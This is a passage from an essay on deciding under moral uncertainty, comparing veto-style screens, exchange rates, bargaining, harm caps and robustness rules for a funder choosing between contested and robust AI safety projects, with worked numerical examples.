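|---|---|---|---|
| Doing nothing | 0 | 0 | 10% |
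| Worst result for each view among all options | 0 | −4 | 50% |
| Worst result for each view among mixtures of C and R | 2 | −4 | 60% |
| Random dictator | 6.8 | −1.6 | 60% |
| Each view spends its own share | 6.8 | −1.6 | 60% |

C's share is low only if the fallback is doing nothing. With that fallback, any agreement must score at least zero on every view, so it must pass the package screen, which here allows C up to a third of the budget. Choosing this fallback brings back the premise that favors inaction. Even with that premise, bargaining gives C some money, while the single-item screen gives it none.

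Nothing in moral psychology or elsewhere seems to determine the right fallback. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt point out that bargaining between theories is only a metaphor, and they see the task as choosing a fallback that yields a satisfactory theory of moral uncertainty. But if the funder picks a fallback because she likes its results, the bargaining model gives her little independent reason to accept them. Rethink Priorities thinks separate spending is a more suitable fallback for an organization whose departments control their own budgets than for an individual.

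A better robust project could change the outcome even with that fallback. If the funder found one worth 7 on the favored view and 1 on the rival, putting the whole budget into it would be better than the 60–40 split on both views, so the representatives could make a deal. The unweighted formula would give the new project about 77% of the money and C about 23%. As a rule of thumb, Rethink Priorities expects a compromise only on projects that are at least half as promising as each worldview's favorite. Project R falls short because it is only a fifth as good as C on the favored view. When the favorites cancel each other out, as in Jane's case, even a mediocre alternative can be good enough for a compromise.

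*Metanormative Methods* claims in a footnote that multiplying the theories' gains together brings back the problem of comparing theories. Kaczmarek and colleagues say it doesn't, and the algebra supports them. Multiplying all the rival view's numbers by ten raises every possible agreement's score by the same factor, so the same agreement wins. An amplified copy of a theory therefore has no more influence than the original, and moving credence from the original to the copy leaves the result of the weighted formula unchanged.

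For grants that can't be divided, Kaczmarek and colleagues suggest a lottery in which each theory's chance of deciding equals the person's credence in it. The representatives can still make deals before the draw, but in the running example they have none to make, so C gets a 60% chance. One of the paper's three authors finds randomizing this way plausible, while another finds it wildly unattractive. The paper's alternative is to choose the option the lottery would be most likely to select, which is C. If the fallback is doing nothing and the funder won't randomize, bargaining selects R instead.

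The result can also depend on which decisions the funder considers together. In one of Greaves and Cotton-Barratt's cases, Jenny finds total utilitarianism and common-sense morality equally plausible. She must either kill one person or let two die, and she must give a million dollars either to homeless people or to reducing extinction risk. The first choice matters much more than the second on the common-sense view, and much less on the utilitarian one. If she makes the choices separately, the Nash solution is to toss a coin each time. If she makes them together, the solution is to let the two die and give the money to reducing extinction risk, which follows each view on the choice it treats as more important.

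Greaves and Cotton-Barratt think any stopping point short of a plan for one's whole life is arbitrary. Kaczmarek and colleagues reply that a person should consider together all the decisions she can make at the time. Jenny can easily settle both questions at once, though nobody can settle all of a lifetime's decisions at once. By this standard, a funder who sets an annual budget should bargain over the whole budget rather than each application.

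In their 2019 draft, Greaves and Cotton-Barratt tentatively ranked bargaining below at least one version of MEC. In the 2024 version, as Kaczmarek and colleagues quote it, they find bargaining neither obviously superior nor clearly inferior to MEC. Bargaining is at least a serious option for someone who rejects exchange rates, and it responds more than the screen does to her credences and to the quality of the projects.

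### The same beliefs under different methods

In 2025 Davis used Rethink Priorities' Moral Parliament Tool to test how much the choice of method matters. He gave equal credence to all the moral theories in the tool, then repeated the test without Nietzscheanism, with only the consequentialist theories, and with unequal credences in popular theories. The options were nine projects, three each from global health, animal welfare and the prevention of global catastrophes.

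*Metanormative Methods* describes how the tool combines worldviews. Its methods include My Favorite Theory, MEC, approval voting, the Borda count and ranked-choice voting, which repeatedly eliminates the option with the fewest first-place votes until one has a majority. Moral Marketplace allocates each worldview's share of the budget according to that worldview, and Nash bargaining starts from that result and searches for deals that improve on it.

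Davis found that, under the same moral and factual assumptions, at least 75% of the money could go to any of the three cause areas, depending on the method. In some cases almost all of it went to one area. He then added a tenth project, aimed at reducing the worst pest-management practices. When he included only consequentialist theories, this changed the Borda results substantially and the other results slightly. He says he added the project just to see what would happen, and he suspects that other additions could cause larger changes.

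Rethink Priorities found a similar spread when it modeled the effective altruism community, a movement that tries to do as much good as possible. It based the model's delegates on a 2019 survey. Two-thirds were utilitarians, and a quarter of those gave weight only to preventing suffering. My Favorite Theory strongly favored projects to prevent catastrophes. MEC split the money between shrimp welfare and an AI project, while ranked-choice voting favored shrimp welfare alone. Approval voting and the two market-based methods divided the money across all three areas.

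The tool's projects are hypothetical, and only some concern catastrophic risk, so a funder can't use these results to decide how to divide a real AI safety budget. The tool also assumes by default that each project's returns diminish with the square root of its funding. This assumption favors spreading money across projects under every worldview, and even My Favorite Theory produces a mixture. Some of the diversification therefore comes from this assumption rather than from compromise between moral views.

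The results show that a person's moral credences can leave her decision unsettled until she chooses a method. Davis thinks someone unsure about both theories and methods probably wouldn't strongly favor any of the three areas. His case for diversifying conflicts with the screen whenever a diversified budget would include a contested project.

### Exchange rates within limits

Even a skeptic can think some exchange rates are more defensible than others. Aboodi (2022) argues in *Normative Uncertainty without Unjustified Value Comparison* that a person's ability to compare moral views can depend on why she is uncertain. In one example, Extani can't decide whether to eat fish because he doesn't know whether to follow W. D. Ross's moral theory or Peter Singer's. He takes both theories as given, and he knows nothing that would let him match their units.

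Another character, Inti, is torn between her own intuitions. She suspects that animal suffering hardly matters compared with human concerns, but also that this attitude is mere prejudice. Avoiding the fish is worth −1 either way, because she would miss a meal she craves. Eating it is worth 1 if the first intuition is right and −6 if the second is. With equal credences, eating it averages −2.5, which is worse than −1, so she should avoid the fish. She can compare the possibilities because she described both in the same unit.

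A funder may have similar knowledge of her own moral doubts, though it may give her only a range of exchange rates. In the running example, the two ways of matching a suffering-focused view with the total view gave rates of 0.5 and 5. Suppose she considers every rate in between defensible, but then decides that the rival view differs mainly in giving less value to happiness. She might then narrow the range to between 0.5 and 1.5. That whole range lies below the break-even rate of 2, and C beats R by 3.6 to 2.4 even at k = 1.5, so she should choose C without knowing the exact rate.

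Other ranges give different answers.

| Defensible values of k | C or doing nothing | C or R |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 to 1.5 | C | C |
| 0.5 to 3 | C | Open |
| 0.5 to 5 | Open | Open |
| 2.5 to 3.5 | C | R |
| Any positive number | Open | Open |

The last row shows how much incomparability the screen assumes. A project does at least as well as doing nothing at every positive exchange rate only if no view rates it below zero, because a high enough rate for a view that did would make the project's average negative. The screen therefore requires a project to pass at exchange rates of a million and one millionth as well as at 1. Someone who gives priority to inaction but accepts limits on k could admit any project that is at least as good as doing nothing at every rate within those limits. She would admit C if her upper limit were no more than 3.75, though she might still be unable to say whether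 C is better than R.

If the exchange rate k could be anywhere from 0.5 to 5, she might try to minimize her largest possible loss. In the favored view's units, she could lose up to 7.2 by choosing C (at k = 5) and up to 3.6 by choosing R (at k = 0.5), which favors R. Dividing each loss by its exchange rate converts it to the rival view's units, where she could lose up to 1.44 by choosing C and up to 7.2 by choosing R, which favors C. The rule therefore needs a common unit and can't resolve the choice for someone who lacks one.

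More confidence in one view could resolve the incomparability. If the funder's credence in the favored view rises from 0.6 to 0.8, the break-even rate rises from 2 to about 5.3, and C is then better at every rate between 0.5 and 5. A much larger benefit from C on the favored view would have the same effect.

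## Other reasons to restrict, and cheaper ways to serve them

A funder can accept exchange rates between moral views and still hesitate to fund project C. She may distrust her own numbers, or think she owes people who reject her morality a justification they could accept. She may want allies, or worry about doing something she can't undo. These are all reasons for caution about C, but a funder who can divide her budget can be cautious in ways that lose less value than a veto.

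### Errors in the estimates

The funder only estimated C's value at 10, and she noticed C because that estimate was high. Suppose she estimates the value of 100 projects that are all really worth 2 on her favored view, with errors that have a standard deviation of 4. Her highest estimate will be about 12 on average, even though that project is also worth only 2. Decision analysts call this overestimation the optimizer's curse.

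The screen does little to prevent it. If two rival views each reject a random half of the list, she picks the highest of about 25 estimates instead of 100, and she overestimates the winner by nearly 8 units instead of 10. The screen also creates errors, because she has to judge whether each project is better or worse than nothing on every view. If a project is really worth 1 on each of five views, and her estimates have independent errors with a standard deviation of 2, it will pass on all five only about 16% of the time.

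The usual remedy is to move each estimate toward the average for projects of its kind, and to move less reliable estimates further. If the true values of such projects average 2 and vary as much as the errors do, the best guess for C is halfway between 10 and 2, which is 6. At k = 1, C's expected choiceworthiness is then 0.6 × 6 − 1.6 = 2.0, the same as R's, so the correction removes C's lead.

But the rival view's numbers are estimates too. If a typical project is worth 0 on that view and the estimates are equally noisy, C's −4 becomes −2 and R's 2 becomes 1. C then scores 2.8 and R scores 1.6. The break-even exchange rate is still 2, because the correction halves both the loss on the favored view from switching to R and the gain on the rival view. Unreliable estimates therefore weaken the case for C only if the estimates in its favor are less reliable than those against it. That could be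 true of a campaign to slow AI, if its benefits depend on guesses about the far future and its harm is a delay in lifesaving medicine.

The funder's credences may also be wrong. MacAskill and colleagues agree with Tarsney that people who change their moral views may be overreacting to new arguments, but add that self-interest, conformity and attachment to the status quo also make people too slow to change. If the funder suspects she is overconfident in her favored view, she can lower her credence in it. At k = 1, she would still choose C unless that credence fell from 60% to below 43%. The screen avoids this calculation, but a mistake about which views belong on the list can exclude a project altogether.

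### Good enough under many assumptions

Someone who doesn't trust any set of probabilities might give up on finding the best option. *What Makes A Good Decision?* (Schwartz, Ben-Haim and Dacso, 2011) proposes robust satisficing instead. A person decides what outcome would be good enough, then picks the option that achieves it under the widest set of circumstances. Engineers and policy analysts use related methods for decisions under deep uncertainty, where nobody can confidently assign probabilities.

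*Tough enough?* (Mogensen and Thorstad 2022) examines this rule as a norm for long-term policy and discusses two challenges to it. One is that the rule may seem plausible only because people are tacitly using probabilities. In the running example, suppose the exchange rate k could be anywhere from 0.5 to 5, and the funder would be satisfied with an expected value of 3 in the favored view's units. C achieves that if k is at most 1.875, and R achieves it if k is at least 2.25. R's range is twice as long as C's. But if she measures in ratios, so that going from 0.5 to 1 counts as much as going from 2.5 to 5, C's range is wider, because its highest rate is 3.75 times its lowest, while R's highest is only 2.2 times its lowest. She seems unable to choose between these measures without some opinion about which exchange rates are more likely.

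The other challenge Mogensen and Thorstad discuss is whether people should settle for a good-enough option rather than look for the best one, counting robustness among its merits. Neither approach requires giving every moral view a veto. An option can be the most robust available even if it does badly under a few assumptions, whereas the screen excludes a project that is slightly worse than doing nothing on a single view.

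Robust decision-making also involves looking for better options. In the flood-planning example in *Institutional Decision-Making Heuristics*, analysts test several policies against many possible futures, use the results to devise new ones, such as different arrangements of flood walls, and test again. A funder could likewise ask its staff to redesign C to remove whatever the rival view objects to. If the redesign made C harmless on the rival view, it would pass the screen, and at k = 1 it would beat the original as long as it kept at least 74% of the benefit on the favored view. Alignment research that guards against near misses is a redesign of this kind.

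### Justifying a risk to people who disagree

In *Acceptable risk under moral uncertainty*, van de Poel (2025) argues that anyone who imposes a risk on others should be able to give the moral reasons for it. He imagines a government that uses MEC to decide on a pandemic lockdown, with 30% credence in utilitarianism, 50% in a theory of social justice and 20% in a libertarian theory. With his invented scores, a full lockdown averages 31, while a partial lockdown and no lockdown each average 26. If citizens ask why they have to stay at home, the government can give them the calculation, but van de Poel thinks this would sound technocratic and would not show which moral reasons prevailed.

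He objects that MEC mixes the weight of the reasons with the probability that each theory is correct, so nobody can tell how much each reason counted. He doesn't object to trade-offs as such, so a government could still say that it had weighed reasons on both sides and found one side stronger. A funder could partly answer him by publishing her reasons along with her numbers. She could say, for example, that C would probably protect a very large number of people, that the main objection to it concerns a smaller harm, and that she finds the view behind that objection less plausible.

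The screen makes it easy for her to justify the projects she funds, since every view on her list accepts them, but her refusals are harder to justify. If C would have saved many lives, it is a weak explanation to say that a view she considers 5% likely rated it slightly worse than nothing. Van de Poel sees a similar fault in maximin, which in his example rejects any lockdown because of the libertarian theory alone. He also notes that several writers think strictly requiring consent is too demanding for collective risks, because it would lead to what Hansson called a "society of stalemates".

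Van de Poel proposes that decision-makers imagine how a choice might turn out, judge each outcome from several moral viewpoints, and try to avoid any outcome that a credible theory finds unacceptable. This gives each theory something like a veto over unacceptable outcomes only, and an outcome can be slightly worse than the alternative without being unacceptable. If every choice could lead to an unacceptable outcome, he would look for the least bad one.

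Public reason liberals defend a stricter requirement, that a government may enforce a law only if it can justify the law to every reasonable person. *Moral Uncertainty and Public Justification* (Barrett and Schmidt, 2024) examines whether moral uncertainty supports this principle. The paper starts from an argument, suggested by John Rawls and Gerald Gaus, that if at least one reasonable person is right about each law, then a law that no reasonable person rejects must be justified. Similarly, if the correct moral view is on the funder's list and she has judged its verdict correctly, no project that passes the screen is worse than doing nothing.

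Barrett and Schmidt object that the argument includes the risk of enforcing a bad law but not the risk of failing to enforce a good one, and that it leaves out how bad each mistake would be. They then suggest two better reasons to favor public justification. First, it is good in itself according to some moral theories and bad in itself according to no plausible theory. Second, many theories require a special justification for coercing people, but none requires one for failing to coerce them. Someone unsure which theory is right should therefore give both reasons some weight.

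The case is strongest if the standard of justification is low. If a law fails a standard as low as not being a disaster, some reasonable person thinks it would be terrible, and there is a real chance that this person is right. "Better than nothing" is a low standard compared with "best available", but a project can fail it by being only slightly worse than nothing. A limit on how much harm a project may do is closer to the lowest standard Barrett and Schmidt consider.

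Even with a low standard, Barrett and Schmidt don't think public justification should be absolute. Suppose a tax on meat would prevent an enormous amount of animal suffering, but some reasonable people reject it because they think animals have no moral status. If a government gives enough credence to the view that animals matter, it should impose the tax. The same problem arises with people in the far future. Barrett and Schmidt refuse to solve it by calling person-affecting views unreasonable, since serious philosophers hold them. They conclude that a lack of public justification is a weighty reason against a law, but one that very high stakes can override. The reason is weightier when more people object and when their objections are stronger.

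This argument concerns coercive laws, and many AI safety grants, such as those for alignment research, don't force people who reject the funder's values to do anything. The argument applies more directly to a campaign for a ten-year halt, which would lead to coercion if it succeeded. But legislators would first have to approve the halt, and opponents could argue and vote against it. The funder needs a stronger justification if she tries to influence policy secretly or bypass that process.

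### Allies and opposition

Work that many people support can attract money, staff and political backing, while work that offends people can provoke a backlash against itself and similar projects. Barrett and Schmidt report a common argument that laws without public justification are less stable and more likely to meet resistance.

There is little direct evidence on how much this matters for AI safety work. Tremlett (2025) hosted an online discussion, *Existential Choices Symposium with Will MacAskill and other special guests*, on whether to prevent extinction or to improve futures in which humanity survives. The participant OscarD suggested that preventing extinction has more potential allies, which makes it easier but also less neglected, and William MacAskill agreed with this framing. Using the US government's value of about $10 million per statistical life, MacAskill also calculated that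 Americans would be willing to pay more than $1 trillion to cut by 0.1 percentage points the risk of a catastrophe that would kill them all. Tremlett doubted that a figure meant for small trade-offs could support this conclusion.

MacAskill still thought the neglect of less popular work mattered more than its lack of allies. He recalled that work on AI takeover had once seemed almost hopeless, with very few places to donate, until research and new organizations changed that. Another participant, David Moss, pointed out that a cause can be less popular in the abstract than some of the projects it supports. For example, promoting democracy might appeal to more people than reducing risks from AI, though he said his group's early work did not suggest this. These are informed opinions, but they don't measure how much support any project would gain or lose.

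The moral views on a funder's list may also differ from those of the people whose support she needs. Hardly anyone opposes preventing extinction, yet it can fail the screen because a strict suffering-focused view rejects it. Targeted work to prevent suffering among digital minds passes, though most people have probably never heard of it. If she wants allies, it makes more sense to ask potential allies what they would support than to exclude everything that any plausible moral view rejects.

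She can also include their support in her estimates. At k = 1, C is worth 4.4 and R is worth 2.0. R would overtake C if each dollar she gave it led other donors to give more than $1.20 to additional work of the same quality. A backlash could also put R ahead if it destroyed more than 40% of C's benefit on the favored view.

A pooled fund is the clearest case for a literal veto. Donors with different moral views might contribute only if each of them could block projects they considered harmful. Leaving aside what the partners would otherwise do with their money, the funder should accept those terms if the pool would be more than 2.2 times her own budget. If the partners agreed to judge the projects as a package instead of vetoing individual ones, a pool about 1.6 times her budget would be enough.

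### Acts that nobody can undo

The funder may learn more about ethics later, so she has a reason to avoid choices she couldn't then reverse. MacAskill and colleagues show how to estimate the value of such learning. They imagine a foundation with $10 million that can buy a year of healthy human life for every $100 it gives to a malaria charity. It could instead spend the money on campaigns against battery cages, and each $100 would improve conditions for 3,800 hens. The foundation's leader is 99% sure that this improvement has no moral value, and thinks there is a 1% chance that it is worth a hundredth of a healthy human year per hen.

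On these numbers, malaria prevention is worth 100,000 human years and the hen campaign has an expected value of 38,000. But if the leader learned that the hens did matter, switching would gain the equivalent of 3.7 million years. A 1% chance of that gain is worth 37,000 years, so the leader could reasonably pay up to $3.7 million for a certain answer. Moral philosophers don't provide certain answers, but if their majority opinion were right 90% of the time, it would be worth about $2.3 million. At 75% it would be worth about $300,000, and at 70% it would be worth nothing, because the leader would fund malaria prevention whatever the philosophers said.

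The same method applies to C and R. At k = 1, a funder who knew which view was right would choose C if it was the favored view and R if it was the rival, which would raise the expected value from 4.4 to 6.8. She should wait for a certain answer if waiting would reduce that value by less than 35%. With an answer that is only 75% reliable, the expected value is 5.0, and she should wait only if waiting would reduce it by less than 12%. If the answer would be less than two-thirds reliable, there is no point in waiting.

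This argument favors keeping money in reserve rather than funding R, because money spent on R is no longer available for C. It is also weaker against some contested projects than others. Suppose C has two equal stages, and after the first the funder will learn which view is right. If she starts with C and switches to R when the rival view turns out to be right, the expected value is 5.6. If she starts with R and switches to C when the favored view turns out to be right, it is 4.4. A contested project that she can stop may therefore be a better starting point than a robust one. Van de Poel similarly recommends decisions that people can adjust as they become less uncertain.

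The screen would make much of this learning worthless, because a change in the funder's credences affects which projects pass only if it adds a view to her list or removes one.

Doing nothing can also be irreversible. In the symposium, Andreas Mogensen said that extinction lasts forever, whereas attempts to improve society's values may fade. MacAskill thought that a permanent lock-in of particular institutions, perhaps enforced by AI, was more likely this century than extinction. If either could happen soon, the wish to preserve future choices might favor contested work to prevent it. A permanent ban on superintelligence would itself close off options in a way that a six-week pause would not. A funder who cares about later moral learning should therefore ask of any project, contested or not, which mistakes she could correct.

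### The price of weaker rules

Suppose the funder again splits her budget between C and R with constant returns, so that if C gets a share x, the whole budget is worth 2 + 8x on the favored view and 2 − 6x on the rival. Under the single-item screen, x must be zero. The package screen lets her raise x until the rival view's total reaches zero. A harm cap lets that total fall below zero by up to a fixed amount, which is one unit in the table. The table assumes she gives C as much as each rule allows.

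| Rule | Share for C | Favored view | Rival view | Expected value at k = 0.5 | At k = 1 | At k = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single-item screen | 0 | 2 | 2 | 1.6 | 2.0 | 3.6 |
| Package screen | 1/3 | 4.67 | 0 | 2.8 | 2.8 | 2.8 |
| Harm cap of one unit | 1/2 | 6 | −1 | 3.4 | 3.2 | 2.4 |
| No restriction | 1 | 10 | −4 | 5.2 | 4.4 | 1.2 |

At k = 1, the package screen loses 1.6 units of expected value and the harm cap loses 1.2, compared with 2.4 for the single-item screen. On the favored view alone, the losses are 53%, 40% and 80% respectively. Replacing the single-item screen with the package screen therefore recovers a third of the expected loss without making the whole program worse than nothing on the rival view. Each further unit of harm that a cap allows adds another 0.4 units of expected value.

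The rules protect against using the wrong exchange rate, as the column for k = 3 shows. If the funder believes that k is 1 but the correct rate is 3, putting everything into C yields 1.2 when R would have yielded 3.6. With the harm cap she gets 2.4, and with the package screen 2.8. The package screen yields 2.8 at every exchange rate, because its total on the rival view is zero, and zero stays zero at any rate. This makes it useful to someone who can't settle on a rate but doesn't want to give up most of C.

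She can also set a harm cap without an exchange rate. The limit of one unit is half the good R would do on the rival view with the whole budget, and that proportion stays the same however she scales the view's numbers. She could allow more harm on views she finds less credible, which isn't possible with the screen.

A rule without a fixed limit is closer to what Barrett and Schmidt recommend. The funder could give any net harm on the rival view extra weight and then maximize as before. At k = 1, she would still put everything into C if she gave harm less than twice its usual weight, but only one-third into C, as under the package screen, if she gave it more than twice. The package screen therefore suits someone who thinks doing harm is more than twice as serious as failing to do an equal amount of good.

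None of these rules protects against bad estimates unless it leaves a margin for error. If C's harm is really −8 instead of −4, the package that seemed neutral on the rival view is worth −1.33, and the mixture under the harm cap is worth −3. To keep the package from doing harm in that case, she would have to cut C's share from a third to a fifth. On her original estimates, that lowers the expected value at k = 1 from 2.8 to about 2.5, which is still better than funding R alone.

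The right rule depends on what worries her. A limit on net harm helps her explain a program to people who hold the rival view, particularly if the harm and the benefits that offset it fall on the same people. If she expects to learn more, she can release C's money in stages. If she doubts her estimates, she should correct them and add a safety margin. If she worries about how allies and opponents will react, she can include their reactions in each project's value.

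### When the full screen is worth its price

The full screen can be worthwhile even below the break-even exchange rate of 2 if the funder judges exceptions poorly. Barrett and Schmidt compare public justification to a ban on torture. Someone who thinks torture could be right in a rare emergency may still want governments never to use it, because officials would often misjudge when such an emergency had arrived.

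The running example shows how often a funder would have to misjudge contested projects before she did better to avoid them. Suppose some projects that look like C have an expected value of 4.4 and the others −4. If she can't tell them apart and more than about 29% are bad, contested projects are worth less on average than R's 2.0. She would then do better to fund only R than to include even a small share of C. A funder with a financial or political interest in contested projects, or one who can't get independent advice, may well be in this position.

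But Barrett and Schmidt add that a strict rule is hard to defend if people can predict when following it would lose a lot of value, because they could write exceptions for those cases into the rule. They give animals and future people as examples, since some reasonable views assign them little or no weight and their numbers are enormous. Much contested AI safety work concerns future people. For that work, a funder who distrusts her own judgment could require independent reviewers to approve each exception, and keep the veto for projects that are coercive or hard to reverse.
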